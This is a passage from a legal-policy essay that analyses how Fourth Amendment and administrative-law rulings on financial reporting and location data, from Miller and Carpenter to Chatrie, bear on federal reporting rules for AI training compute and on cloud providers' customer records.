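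In a second Texas case, two businesses sued in El Paso. Their complaint, filed by the Institute for Justice (2025), a public-interest law firm, included a claim directly under the Fourth Amendment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*, the court granted them an injunction in October 2025, adopting the San Antonio court's reasoning and adding little of its own.

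### The California ruling on procedure

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California (2025) also blocked the $200 order, for every covered business in its district, but only under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in July 2026 by two votes to one, with Judge Lee dissenting over whether the shop had proved irreparable harm. Both courts expressly declined to decide the Fourth Amendment claim. Papers, Please! (2026), an anti-surveillance blog, complained that neither court had considered the customers' rights.

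The appeals court first objected that Congress had authorised FinCEN to go below $10,000 only by "order". In administrative law, an order resolves a matter between particular parties, and a rule sets policy for a whole class. The judges looked at what FinCEN had done rather than the name it had used, and found that a duty on every money services business in 30 ZIP codes was probably a rule. FinCEN should therefore have published a proposal and considered public comments. It had also probably acted arbitrarily by ignoring the cost of compliance. The government's only evidence that FinCEN had considered cost was a memorandum dated "March XX", full of tracked changes and with the director's approval left blank. The government's lawyer could not explain the "XX" to the district judge.

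This part of the litigation applies more easily to compute reporting than the constitutional part does, because the same procedural statute generally covers the Commerce Department. BIS planned to set the threshold for its January 2024 training reports in interpretive rules, which an agency can normally issue without inviting comments. A provider could now argue that a threshold that determines who must report is a full rule, whatever BIS calls it. Commerce might answer that the statute exempts foreign affairs functions. That argument could succeed for reports on foreign customers but would be much less convincing for reports on American ones. BIS handled cost better than FinCEN did, because it published an estimate of the burden with its September proposal.

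### The later $1,000 orders

The $200 order expired in September 2025. FinCEN replaced it the next day with one that set the threshold at $1,000 and added areas in Arizona and Texas, and in March 2026 issued a third that extended to New Mexico. Both replacements exempted businesses that an injunction protected from the first order. *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Institute for Justice, reports that on September 2, 2026, FinCEN renewed the $1,000 threshold for parts of Texas and New Mexico but dropped California and Arizona, which are both in the Ninth Circuit.

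The government's appeal in the San Antonio case could still produce a Fifth Circuit ruling on the Fourth Amendment. The court, which covers Texas, heard argument on November 3, 2025. The judges seemed inclined to keep the injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025), and Judge Elrod called the choice of ZIP codes "random". That remark fits the procedural claims at least as well as the constitutional one, so the court could affirm without mentioning the Fourth Amendment. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi* still listed the case as ongoing in late August 2026.

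### Ownership reports without a threshold

The Corporate Transparency Act, part of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, made most small companies tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them. They had to give each person's full legal name, date of birth, address and government identification, and report any change within 30 days. No payment or other event triggered the duty. Unlike a compute threshold, the Act's size limit exempted larger companies, those with more than 20 employees and more than $5 million in annual sales.

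A business association and a property manager challenged the Act in Alabama. The district judge struck it down in March 2024, concluding that Congress had no power to pass it because it regulated incorporation, which he did not consider commerce. He didn't decide the Fourth Amendment question. The Eleventh Circuit reversed in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2025). Judge Brasher reasoned that the Act ended anonymous business dealings by existing companies, and that those dealings were economic activity with a large combined effect on interstate trade.

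He then rejected the Fourth Amendment claim in about two pages. The plaintiffs argued the Act allowed searches without suspicion for general law enforcement. He applied *California Bankers* and its *Morton Salt* test, and found a uniform duty with "nothing arbitrary or discretionary about its application". The information was limited, and no more detailed than the bank reports of 1974. The Act also restricted who could see the data, required the Treasury to protect it, and provided for audits. He did not mention *Carpenter*, the case on which Judge Biery had relied, in his discussion of this claim.

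The government's task was easier because the plaintiffs brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written rather than its application to one company. Such a challenge fails if the law has a plainly legitimate range of uses. A company with an unusual reason for secrecy could still sue over its own report. The decision binds only federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In March 2025, a federal judge in western Michigan had reached the opposite conclusion in *Small Business Association of Michigan v. Bessent*, holding that the Act's reports were an unreasonable search.

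By the time the Eleventh Circuit ruled, most American companies no longer had to report. The administration had chosen to exempt domestic companies, without a court requiring it, through an interim FinCEN rule in March 2025. FinCEN now requires reports only from foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, which need not name their American owners. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act* (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, 2025) explains that the ruling covers the wider statute that Congress passed. A later administration could therefore try to restore the domestic reports and cite the decision in their favour.

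The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on either the commerce question or the Fourth Amendment question, but it may still do so. In May 2026, Texas Top Cop Shop, a company that had won an injunction against the Act in Texas before the Supreme Court stayed the injunction, petitioned the justices to review the Act (Texas Top Cop Shop, 2026). In a brief supporting the challenge, the Michigan association warned that forcing citizens to supply private information for use in prosecuting them invites abuse (SBAM, 2026).

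### A database of every trade

The SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail is closer to a live feed than to a periodic report. The SEC ordered the stock exchanges and the brokers' own regulatory body to design, build and pay for it. FinRegRag's *Challenge to the SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail* says that the exchanges and that body use it to watch the markets, investigate misconduct and reconstruct events, and that the SEC has constant access. It records every order, change, cancellation and trade in listed shares and options, with data linking each one to a customer. A compute equivalent would be a shared database, open to BIS at any time, that records every cloud rental.

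In April 2024 the policy group NCPPR (2024) and other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Texas, arguing that the SEC had no statutory authority for the database and that collecting everyone's trades was an unreasonable search. The SEC (2024) relied on the third-party doctrine in its broadest form, replying that the Fourth Amendment did not apply because investors had voluntarily given the information to their brokers and the SEC was only compiling it. If a court accepted that argument, a database of cloud rentals would seem to raise no constitutional problem for customers either.

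No court appears to have decided whether the SEC is right. In June 2025 the SEC asked for a pause while it reworked the system, according to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, by a supporter of the plaintiffs, says Judge Albright agreed, provided brokers kept reporting in the meantime. Lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, were still discussing the case as live in January 2026.

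The SEC did lose a related case on agency procedure. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the court found the SEC's 2023 plan for sharing the database's costs arbitrary and threw it out, but left the system intact. In the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order Used to Fund*, the plaintiffs' lawyers conceded that the court had not decided whether the database was lawful.

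The SEC dropped the most sensitive fields without a court order, telling brokers on February 10, 2025 that they no longer had to report an individual's name, address or year of birth, according to Katten's *SEC Grants Further Relief From Including Personally Identifiable Information in CAT Reporting*. Brokers must still send a transformed version of the person's social security or taxpayer number, presumably so that regulators can follow one investor across several brokers. A cloud database could likewise replace customer names with codes, but a developer renting 20,000 chips may be easy to recognise without its name.

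| Duty | Decision | Fourth Amendment | Other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 cash reports | U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, May 2025 | Likely violation | Likely breach of agency procedure |
| $200 cash reports | Ninth Circuit, July 2026 | Not decided | Likely breach of agency procedure |
| Ownership reports | Northern District of Alabama, March 2024 | Not decided | Beyond Congress's powers |
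| Ownership reports | Western District of Michigan, March 2025 | Violation | Not the basis of the ruling |
| Ownership reports | Eleventh Circuit, December 2025 | No violation on its face | Within the commerce power |
| Trade database | Eleventh Circuit, July 2025 | Not decided | Funding plan arbitrary |

### What seems to have helped

A short form helps a reporting rule survive a court challenge, but it was not enough for the $200 border order. FinCEN used its standard cash report, which collects much the same facts as the report the Supreme Court approved in 1974, plus some additions, such as an email address and an identity document number. The number of filers doesn't explain the results either. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the ownership reports even though they covered far more businesses than the border order did, since Congress found that Americans form more than two million companies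 a year.

A better explanation is how often the duty interrupts ordinary business. A company names its owners once and updates the report when something changes, while a border shop would have had to file a report for nearly every customer. Threshold reports on training runs rarely interrupt business, because even a large developer starts few runs above 10²⁶ operations in a year.

All three programmes had a stated purpose, but the evidence for it mattered more. Congress held a hearing and made findings before it passed the ownership rule. Judge Biery, by contrast, found nothing in FinCEN's record on how many small transactions were criminal, and noted that FinCEN's own sources pointed to other methods of laundering. BIS would have the same difficulty if it could not explain why runs above its chosen threshold deserve attention.

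The Eleventh Circuit's emphasis on uniformity should also worry a drafter who wants flexibility. The September 2024 proposal would have let BIS vary its follow-up questions from company to company, and those questions would have gone well beyond the four facts that satisfied Judge Brasher. Individual demands may avoid public comment, since the Ninth Circuit accepted that orders to specific companies, based on particular facts, might not be rules. But an agency that takes this route can no longer argue that it treats everyone alike, and would need a good reason for choosing each recipient.

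The evidence for this is thin. Only one appeals court has ruled on the Fourth Amendment in any of these disputes, and it did so briefly and on a facial challenge. The Texas rulings are predictions about how the case will end. The programmes differed from one another in several ways, so nobody can tell which feature decided the outcome. It would be reasonable to rely on these cases for a report with a few fields and a high threshold, but risky for anything close to the trade database.

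### How a fixed number drifts

Consumer prices have risen roughly eightfold since the Treasury issued the $10,000 rule in April 1972. An equivalent threshold would now be about $80,000, and today's $10,000 is worth about $1,250 in 1972 money. The reporting duty therefore reaches much smaller transactions than those the Supreme Court considered, though nobody has lowered the threshold. FinCEN's $200 threshold is about $25 in 1972 money, and its later $1,000 threshold is about $125. A defender of the rule could reply that people use less cash now, so a $10,000 cash payment may be as unusual as it ever was. Courts still treat the 1974 decision as good law, and inflation alone has not led them to reopen it.

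A fixed FLOP threshold would drift the same way, but much faster. On a chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. If the cost of an operation halves every two and a half years, roughly in line with the past record of AI chips, the same run would cost about $17 million after seven and a half years, or one-eighth as much. Inflation took more than half a century to reduce the real value of the cash threshold by a similar proportion. After fifteen years, the run would cost about $2 million.

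By then the rule might cover hundreds of companies and university laboratories instead of the 15 or fewer that BIS expected in 2024. A challenger could argue that such runs are no longer abnormally large. Officials may want a lower threshold, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. A run of 10²³ operations, Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models, costs about $140,000 at the same assumed price, which many university groups could afford. The government would need specific evidence of biological risk to defend requiring reports at that level.

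A statute can limit the drift by requiring the agency to review the threshold every year or two, with public comment, or by letting the duty expire unless Congress renews it. It can also add a second condition that doesn't depend on chip prices, such as the $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53. Inflation will erode that figure too, as it does the cash threshold, but more slowly than cheaper computing erodes a compute threshold.

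## Testing access to records held by others

A threshold determines how many customers a rule covers, but not what officials must show before they read a customer's file. When the file stays with the provider, that showing is the customer's main protection. The SEC relied on the third-party doctrine to defend its trade database. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court decisions of the 1970s, on bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The Court has since declined twice to extend those decisions to records of where a person's phone has been, most recently on June 29, 2026. All of these cases apply to compute only by analogy.

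### Bank records and the risk of disclosure

In January 1973, firemen fighting a fire at a warehouse Mitch Miller rented in Kathleen, Georgia, found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Two weeks later, Treasury agents served subpoenas on the presidents of his two banks, demanding every record of his accounts since the previous October. The banks complied without telling him. One gave the agents copies of a deposit slip and one or two cheques, and the other copied all his cheques and deposit slips and five statements. Prosecutors used the cheques at trial to prove steps in the conspiracy, such as renting a truck and buying metal pipe.

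Miller asked the trial court to exclude the copies because the subpoenas were defective. A prosecutor's office had filled in blank subpoena forms, which called for the records on a day when no grand jury was sitting. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), seven Supreme Court justices held that he could not raise the objection. Justice Powell, who had written the cautious separate opinion in *California Bankers*, wrote for the majority that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records, so any defect in the subpoenas did not violate his rights.

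Powell first reasoned that Miller neither owned nor possessed the records, which were the banks' own accounts of transactions to which they were parties. Miller also had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the contents, even those of the original cheques rather than the microfilm copies. A cheque is an instrument for use in commerce, not a confidential message. Miller had voluntarily given the banks all the information, and their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. A depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another", that the other will tell the government, even if he shared the information for one limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep it confidential. Powell drew this rule largely from cases in which suspects had confided in informers.

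Miller also argued that the Bank Secrecy Act changed the position, because the government had forced the banks to copy his cheques and then collected the copies, avoiding the rules that would have applied if it had come to him directly. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that many banks had traditionally kept such records, and that the Act only ensured they would exist when investigators needed them. Powell added that there would be no intrusion on the depositor even if the banks had acted solely as government agents in copying the cheques and obeying the subpoenas. The most useful point for anyone drafting a rule on standing customer records is that forcing a provider to keep a record does not, by itself, give the customer a right in that record.

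In a footnote, Powell left some room for a different result by contrasting the "narrowly directed" subpoenas in Miller's case with a wide-ranging official inquiry into the intimate details of someone's life, conducted without any outside review. In another footnote, he called the banks' failure to notify Miller "unattractive" but legally irrelevant.

Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the lack of notice was unconstitutional. He adopted the reasoning of the California Supreme Court, which had reached the opposite result in *Burrows v. Superior Court* (1974) under a nearly identical clause of the state constitution. The California court thought that customers expect a bank to use their records only for banking, unless legal process compels disclosure. It also doubted that customers share this information by choice, since nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account,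 and it said that the records together amount to a "virtual current biography". Justice Marshall wrote briefly that, as he had predicted in *California Bankers*, the Court now found the customer's claim too late.

*Burrows* matters to a state that wants its own compute rule, because a state constitution can protect records that the federal one does not. Congress also responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which generally required federal agencies to notify bank customers and give them a chance to object. The Act covers financial institutions, so cloud customers cannot use it.

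In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to telephones. Police had asked the phone company, without a warrant, to record the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled from his home. The Court held that the suspect had no reasonable expectation of privacy in those numbers because he had conveyed them to the company to make his calls. The company's recording device did not capture the conversations, which *Katz* continued to protect.

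### Seven days of phone locations

For almost forty years, *Miller* and *Smith* seemed to cover nearly any record that a business held about a customer. Then a series of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores around Detroit were robbed. One of four arrested men confessed, named 15 accomplices and gave investigators some of their phone numbers, according to the UNC School of Government's case summary, *Carpenter v. United States*. Prosecutors obtained court orders for the location records of one accomplice, Timothy Carpenter. As Justia's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) explains, the Stored Communications Act required them to show only reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant and material to an investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause.

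A phone company logs the time and the antenna whenever a phone connects to its network. One carrier handed over 127 days of Carpenter's records, which placed his phone near four of the robberies. A court had ordered another carrier to produce seven days of records. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search and that the government generally needed a warrant to do so.

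The *Summary of Supreme Court's Decision in Carpenter v. United States* (2018) by ZwillGen, a law firm, lists the main considerations as the breadth of the data, its automatic collection, and how much it reveals about a person's life. Carpenter's phone had logged his position an average of 101 times a day, and people take their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Carriers keep these logs on everyone, so police can pick a suspect today and cheaply reconstruct where he went last month, which was impossible in 1990.

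Roberts also thought that phone users do not share their location in the ordinary sense of the word, because the phone generates the record whenever it connects and living without a phone is hardly practical. Brennan made much the same argument about bank accounts in 1976, but the Court rejected it. When the Court later accepted the argument for phones, it did not reconsider it for banks.

Roberts called the decision narrow. He did not decide whether obtaining less than seven days of records is a search, and he said that *Miller* and *Smith* still stood. He also said that the Court was not considering collection techniques that involve foreign affairs or national security. That statement leaves the question open and does not exempt those techniques, but the government would surely cite it in defence of a compute rule, since BIS justified both of its 2024 proposals partly on national security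 grounds.

### When a subpoena is not enough

The *Carpenter* dissenters also had an objection separate from the third-party doctrine. Justice Alito argued that an order to produce documents differs from a search by officers. Courts had therefore applied only the looser *Morton Salt* test, even when the documents belonged to the person who received the order. He thought someone who did not own the documents should not get stronger protection than their owner.

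Roberts replied that the Court had never allowed the government to subpoena a third party for records in which the suspect had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If calling a demand a subpoena were enough to avoid the warrant requirement, he wrote, officials could collect private letters or the contents of a phone out of curiosity. He expected subpoenas to still be enough in the great majority of investigations and required a warrant only in the rare case where the suspect has a legitimate privacy interest in records held by someone else.

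After *Carpenter*, the nature of the record matters more than the form of the demand. An agency can use an administrative subpoena to get a record that falls under *Miller*. If the customer has a protected interest in the record, a subpoena served on the provider is generally not enough in a criminal investigation, even if the provider is willing to comply.

### Google's three-step search

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security footage suggested he was talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time. The warrant went to Google, which at the time stored data from a service called Location History. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor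 of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had turned the service on. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

As described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the warrant set out three steps:

1. Google would give the police location data, without names, for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. It found 19 users.
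2. The police would try to shorten the list, and Google would give them two hours of data on the remaining phones, including their movements outside the circle. The police chose nine users.
3. The police would try to shorten the list again, and Google would then identify the users who were left. The police chose three, and one of them was Okello Chatrie.

The warrant gave the police no criteria for shortening the list. They first asked for further data on all 19 users, and Justice Jackson noted that they narrowed the request only because Google insisted. For three of the nine users, the second step revealed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital.

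Chatrie tried to exclude the evidence. The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly invalid but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, held that there was no search because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full court then split seven to seven on that question and affirmed the trial judge's decision in a single sentence. In the opinions reproduced by FindLaw, one judge wrote that judges should not make grand constitutional pronouncements "merely because we can", so he would decide the case on good faith alone.

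### Two hours is still a search

The government's main argument in the U.S. Supreme Court was that obtaining two hours of location data reveals too little to count as a search. *Carpenter* had left that possibility open, but Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected the argument. A single visit to a psychiatrist, a criminal defence lawyer or an abortion clinic can be as private as a month of commuting. Police who can choose the place and the hour can also target such a visit, or find out who attended a political rally.

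Kagan then argued more generally that the Fourth Amendment applies however small the intrusion. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The recording in *Katz* was a search even though agents captured only 18 minutes of conversation. The government conceded that following someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that an officer cannot know in advance what he will find, so the legality of a search cannot depend on the result.

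Kagan also thought that a short time window was a weaker limit than it appeared, because Google's database contained every user's movements and the police could look back and choose the two hours that interested them. She described this ability as more of a practical benefit to the government than a restraint on it, and compared the database to a "virtual panopticon", after the prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate.

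### Sharing with Google

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. It argued that Carpenter could not have avoided creating his location records without giving up his phone, whereas Chatrie had chosen to turn on an optional service that about two-thirds of account holders did not use. In the government's view, Location History was therefore more like bank deposit records than a carrier's cell-tower records.

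The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that the choice was meaningful. Google prompted users repeatedly and told Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service. The prompt did not disclose how often or how precisely Google would record their location, or that it might give the data to the police. Kagan also asked what share of users would have to sign up before a service became unavoidable, and whether people would lose their rights if it later became less popular. Her broadest answer was that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires opting in to something, and that a user does not give up the Amendment's protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

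Kagan found Location History more personal than a carrier's records. Few people know that carriers keep antenna logs, but Google's users consulted their Location History to remember a restaurant or a holiday, and they could edit it. She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them.

That comparison could matter more to cloud customers than the holding does. The Court had never squarely held that the Fourth Amendment protects a document on someone else's server. It did not do so in *Chatrie* either, because the case concerned location data, but the majority assumed in its argument that such documents are protected. The comparison does not strictly bind lower courts, but I expect few judges to disregard a passage that five justices joined.

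### What remains for the Fourth Circuit

The U.S. Supreme Court found that a search had occurred, but the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. The Court therefore left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each step of the warrant had probable cause and enough particularity, meaning enough detail to keep officers from setting the limits of the search themselves. The majority also left officers free to act without a warrant in a genuine emergency. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps invalid immediately, because they let officers demand more data without going back to the magistrate.

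The Fourth Circuit does not appear to have ruled in Chatrie's case by early October 2026. The UNC School of Government predicts in *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) that the good-faith exception will almost certainly decide the case. That exception allows prosecutors to use evidence obtained under a defective warrant if the officers reasonably relied on the warrant. The Fourth Circuit could therefore affirm the conviction without deciding whether a geofence warrant can be valid.

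### Gorsuch's property approach

Justice Gorsuch agreed that the police had searched Chatrie's data, but he would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He asked whether anyone seriously believes that Americans expect no privacy in records held by their banks, doctors or pharmacists. He also found the majority's distinctions unconvincing, because he could not see why a bank customer truly shares his records if Chatrie had not truly shared his location.

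Gorsuch's alternative starts with the Amendment's words "papers" and "effects". He cited evidence that people in 1791 understood "effects" to mean almost any personal property. Google's contract called the location data the user's own information. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete it, and Google promised to keep others out. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Gorsuch concluded that the data belonged to Chatrie, just as a car still belongs to its owner after he gives the keys to a valet. In his view, the government searched the data when it made Google look through it, and again when officers examined the results.

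Under this approach, a court would begin with the contract and state property law. Customers would have a strong claim to anything they can edit, remove or keep others from using, and a weak claim to an entry the company makes in its own ledger. No other justice joined the opinion, and Kagan rejected its premise in a footnote, writing that privacy interests do not depend on property rights. Still, a customer who wants Gorsuch's vote in a later case should make the property argument from the start, since he has complained that litigants often fail to.

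### The dissents

Justice Alito first objected that the Court should not have decided the question, because Chatrie would almost certainly lose under the good-faith exception and Google can no longer search Location History for the police. Since July 2025, Google has stored that data on users' own devices. Justice Thomas joined only this part of the dissent.

Alito then argued that the search claim failed under every earlier understanding of the Amendment. In the nation's first century, an order to produce documents was not a search. He imagined a travel agency that kept a detailed record of a client's road trips with the client's permission. A grand jury could have subpoenaed that record, and the client could not have objected. Chatrie also did not own the facts about where he had been. The police received a spreadsheet of those facts that Google had prepared from its files.

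Alito thought that *Miller* led to the same result. In his view, Google was not a neutral custodian, because it used the data to sell advertising, and it told users that it might share their information with law enforcement. He also thought that the three features that had mattered most in *Carpenter* were missing. The data covered only two hours, the search centred on a public place, and users could decline the service and still have a working phone. Justice Barrett joined these parts of his opinion. In a separate one-paragraph dissent, she said that she did not object to *Carpenter*, but that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that he had voluntarily disclosed.

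Alito finally asked which records the police now need a warrant to obtain. Bank and card records can reveal a person's religion, politics and medical care as clearly as a map can, yet *Miller* still lets the police obtain them without one. He wrote that Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments still fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine", but predicted that this would not last. Barrett did not join that prediction. For now, the passage helps the government, because even the justice most alarmed by the decision thinks it did not change the rule for purchase and payment records.

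### What is left of the third-party doctrine

The Court distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* in both location cases without overruling either. Lower courts must keep applying *Miller* and *Smith* to records of the same kind, even if they think the later cases have weakened the reasoning of those two decisions.

| Decision | Record | Why the company had it | What officials used | A search of the customer? |
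|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Miller*, 1976 | Cheques, deposit slips and statements | A federal rule required copies; many banks already made them | Subpoena | No |
| *Smith*, 1979 | Dialled numbers | Police asked the phone company to record them | A request | No |
| *Carpenter*, 2018 | Seven days of antenna records | The carrier used them to run its network | Court order, without probable cause | Yes |
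| *Chatrie*, 2026 | Two hours of location data | The customer had turned on a service | Warrant | Yes |

Commentators disagree about how much of the doctrine survives. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) describes a holding about location data that applies notwithstanding the doctrine. NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, calls the doctrine "curtailed", and the UNC School of Government thinks *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on its use for digital information generally. A casebook author went further in the title of a blog post, TeachPrivacy's *Is the Fourth Amendment Third Party Doctrine Dead?*

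State and lower-court rulings so far support a more cautious answer. In *The Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine*, Fallon (2026) warns businesses that hold customer data that the law is changing, but also points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, so another court might now decide the question differently. No court seems to have published a decision since June 2026 on whether *Chatrie* protects bank, billing or account records.

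The best-known defence of the doctrine is a 2009 article by the law professor Orin Kerr. Kerr argued that criminals once had to go out and meet people, where the police could watch them, but third parties such as telephone companies and banks let them carry out those steps from home. If the Constitution protected the third parties' records, criminals could use intermediaries to conceal the parts of a crime that were once visible. In Kerr's view, the doctrine restores the old balance and gives officers a rule they can apply without knowing how a piece of information reached a company. A similar argument can be made for compute. A developer that builds its own data centre needs land, construction crews and a large power supply, all of which outsiders can see, while a developer that rents leaves little trace except in the provider's records.

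Critics answer that sharing something with one company for one purpose is different from publishing it. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* makes the argument from contract, saying that the common law would have treated a provider's promise of confidentiality as binding and that *Miller* let judges disregard it. I find this persuasive for material that a company merely stores, but less so for records of its own sales. A seller needs to know what it sold and to whom, so those records are still its own even if it promised to keep them confidential.

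The Court has no majority for abolishing the third-party doctrine. Gorsuch would abolish it, but the five justices in the *Chatrie* majority worked around it. *Carpenter* looks secure because Barrett and that majority accept it. A drafter can therefore expect both lines of cases to remain in force and courts to argue over which one a new type of record resembles.

### Asking for only a little

Under *Chatrie*, officials conduct a search even if they request only one hour of a record that the Fourth Amendment protects. Suppose a compute rule let BIS see a customer's stored files, but only those from the day a training run began. The government would still have to justify a search, but the one-day limit would help it show particularity, because courts consider how much time and material a search covers.

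A record that falls under *Miller* does not gain protection just because an official asks for very little of it or the provider stores it beside something private. At the third step in *Chatrie*, Google gave the police names and contact details together with location data, and the Court did not say whether a demand for the names alone would have been a search. Under *Miller* and *Smith*, it probably would not have been. A drafter can avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring providers to keep identity and payment records separate from anything that shows what a customer stores or does, and by requiring officials to request each kind separately.

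It is harder to say whether a very large quantity of unprotected records can become protected. The government could quote Kagan's remark that the Amendment applies regardless of the quantity of information, and argue that protection depends on the type of record. A customer could reply that quantity was central to *Carpenter*, where the Court contrasted an exhaustive chronicle with the limited information in *Miller*. Ten thousand entries may reveal a pattern that no single entry shows. The Supreme Court has never held that ordinary business records became protected because of their quantity alone, and the card records that Alito described would be the obvious first candidates. Until it does, the government has a stronger case for access to a billing history than to a minute-by-minute log of activity.

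### Choosing from a database of everyone

The Court's concern about all-encompassing databases seems at first to apply to standing customer records. These records cover every customer, most of whom no one suspects of anything. They let officials look back in time, and a legal retention period, like the one in the January 2024 proposal, guarantees how far back they can look. A challenger would argue that the government had ordered the creation of the kind of database that worried the justices in *Chatrie*.

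Wide coverage cannot be enough on its own, because the banks' microfilm in *Miller* also covered everyone and reached back years, and the Court has left that decision in place. The location databases differed in what they revealed about each person, including movements inside private places. A list of companies and the number of chips each rented covers every customer but reveals little about any of them. The comparison with *Chatrie* would be much stronger if the rule also required a log of each program a customer ran.

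A challenger might also argue that customers do not voluntarily share information that the law forces a provider to collect. *Miller* rejected this argument directly, and a lower court could not easily ignore that, although the argument has some appeal after *Carpenter*. Customers lost both in *Miller*, where the government had required the records, and in *Smith*, where it had requested them. The customers who won were those whose data a company had collected for its own purposes or the customers'.

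Officials can query such a database in two ways. They can name a customer and ask for its file, as the agents did with Miller. Or they can describe a pattern, such as every account that rented more than 20,000 chips in March, and ask who fits it. The second query resembles a geofence, because officials begin without a suspect and the provider has to check everyone. *Miller* offers less support for it, since Powell stressed that the subpoenas before him were narrow. However, his reservation concerned intimate personal affairs, and chip rentals are not obviously among them.

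The closest decision on such a query favours the government. The Internal Revenue Service had demanded records from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and a court narrowed the demand to accounts with at least $20,000 in one type of transaction in a year. It still covered more than 14,000 customers. One of them sued, and in *Harper v. Werfel* (2024) the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, relied on *Miller* to reject his Fourth Amendment claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. A chip threshold would work much like the $20,000 one, though customers can now argue that *Chatrie* has weakened *Harper*.

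If a court treated the compute records as protected, an ordinary warrant would suit a regulator badly, because probable cause concerns evidence of a crime and training a large model is not a crime. Kagan stated the warrant requirement for officers looking for criminal evidence. An agency that only wanted to check whether developers had filed their reports would ask a court to apply the more flexible rules for regulatory inspections, which usually require a chance for precompliance review instead of a warrant. *Chatrie* does not settle whether those rules would be enough for a customer's protected records held by a provider.

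## Sorting cloud compute records by protection

A cloud provider's files on one developer can include ordinary invoices and the AI model itself, and the Fourth Amendment treats the two differently. No court appears to have ruled on any of these records, so a lawyer has to compare each one with the bank slips in *Miller* or with a private document. The comparison depends mostly on whether the provider needs the information to sell its service and how much it reveals.

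Suppose an American developer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days. The provider might hold the following:

| Record | What an entry might contain | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| Name and payment details | Company name, owners, billing contact, card number | None |
| Chips and hours | 20,000 chips, March 1 to April 29 | None |
| Network addresses | The address that logged in at 11:42 p.m. | Probably none, but a long log is less certain |
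| Power and network readings | The power each chip drew, second by second | Uncertain |
| Job names and logs | A job called "bio-filter-test-3" and the messages it printed | Depends on who wrote the entry |
| Code, training data and weights | The files themselves | Probably protected |

Lu, writing before *Chatrie*, similarly concluded that usage metrics are probably unprotected and that encrypted content is protected, but some of her reasons now need adjusting.

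### Names, bills and network addresses

A provider needs a name and a means of payment to charge a customer, and *Miller* denied protection to bank records that revealed far more. The customer could argue that the names on an account sometimes reveal more than a debt, such as who is quietly funding a new laboratory. For that argument to succeed in federal court, a majority of the Supreme Court would have to overrule *Miller*, and so far only Justice Gorsuch has called for that. The argument has a better chance under a state constitution like California's.

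The number of chips and the hours of use describe the provider's own product. Lu compares them to dialled telephone numbers and the addresses on an email, which companies record for routine business purposes. A business purpose cannot be enough by itself to justify weaker protection, because phone carriers also kept antenna records for business purposes and the Supreme Court protected those in *Carpenter*. A firmer reason is that the provider was a party to the rental and the total reveals little about anyone's life. A developer would object that the total is a trade secret, since a competitor could use it to estimate the size and release date of the developer's next model. That harm is real but commercial, and the usual remedy is to restrict how officials may use the figure once they have it.

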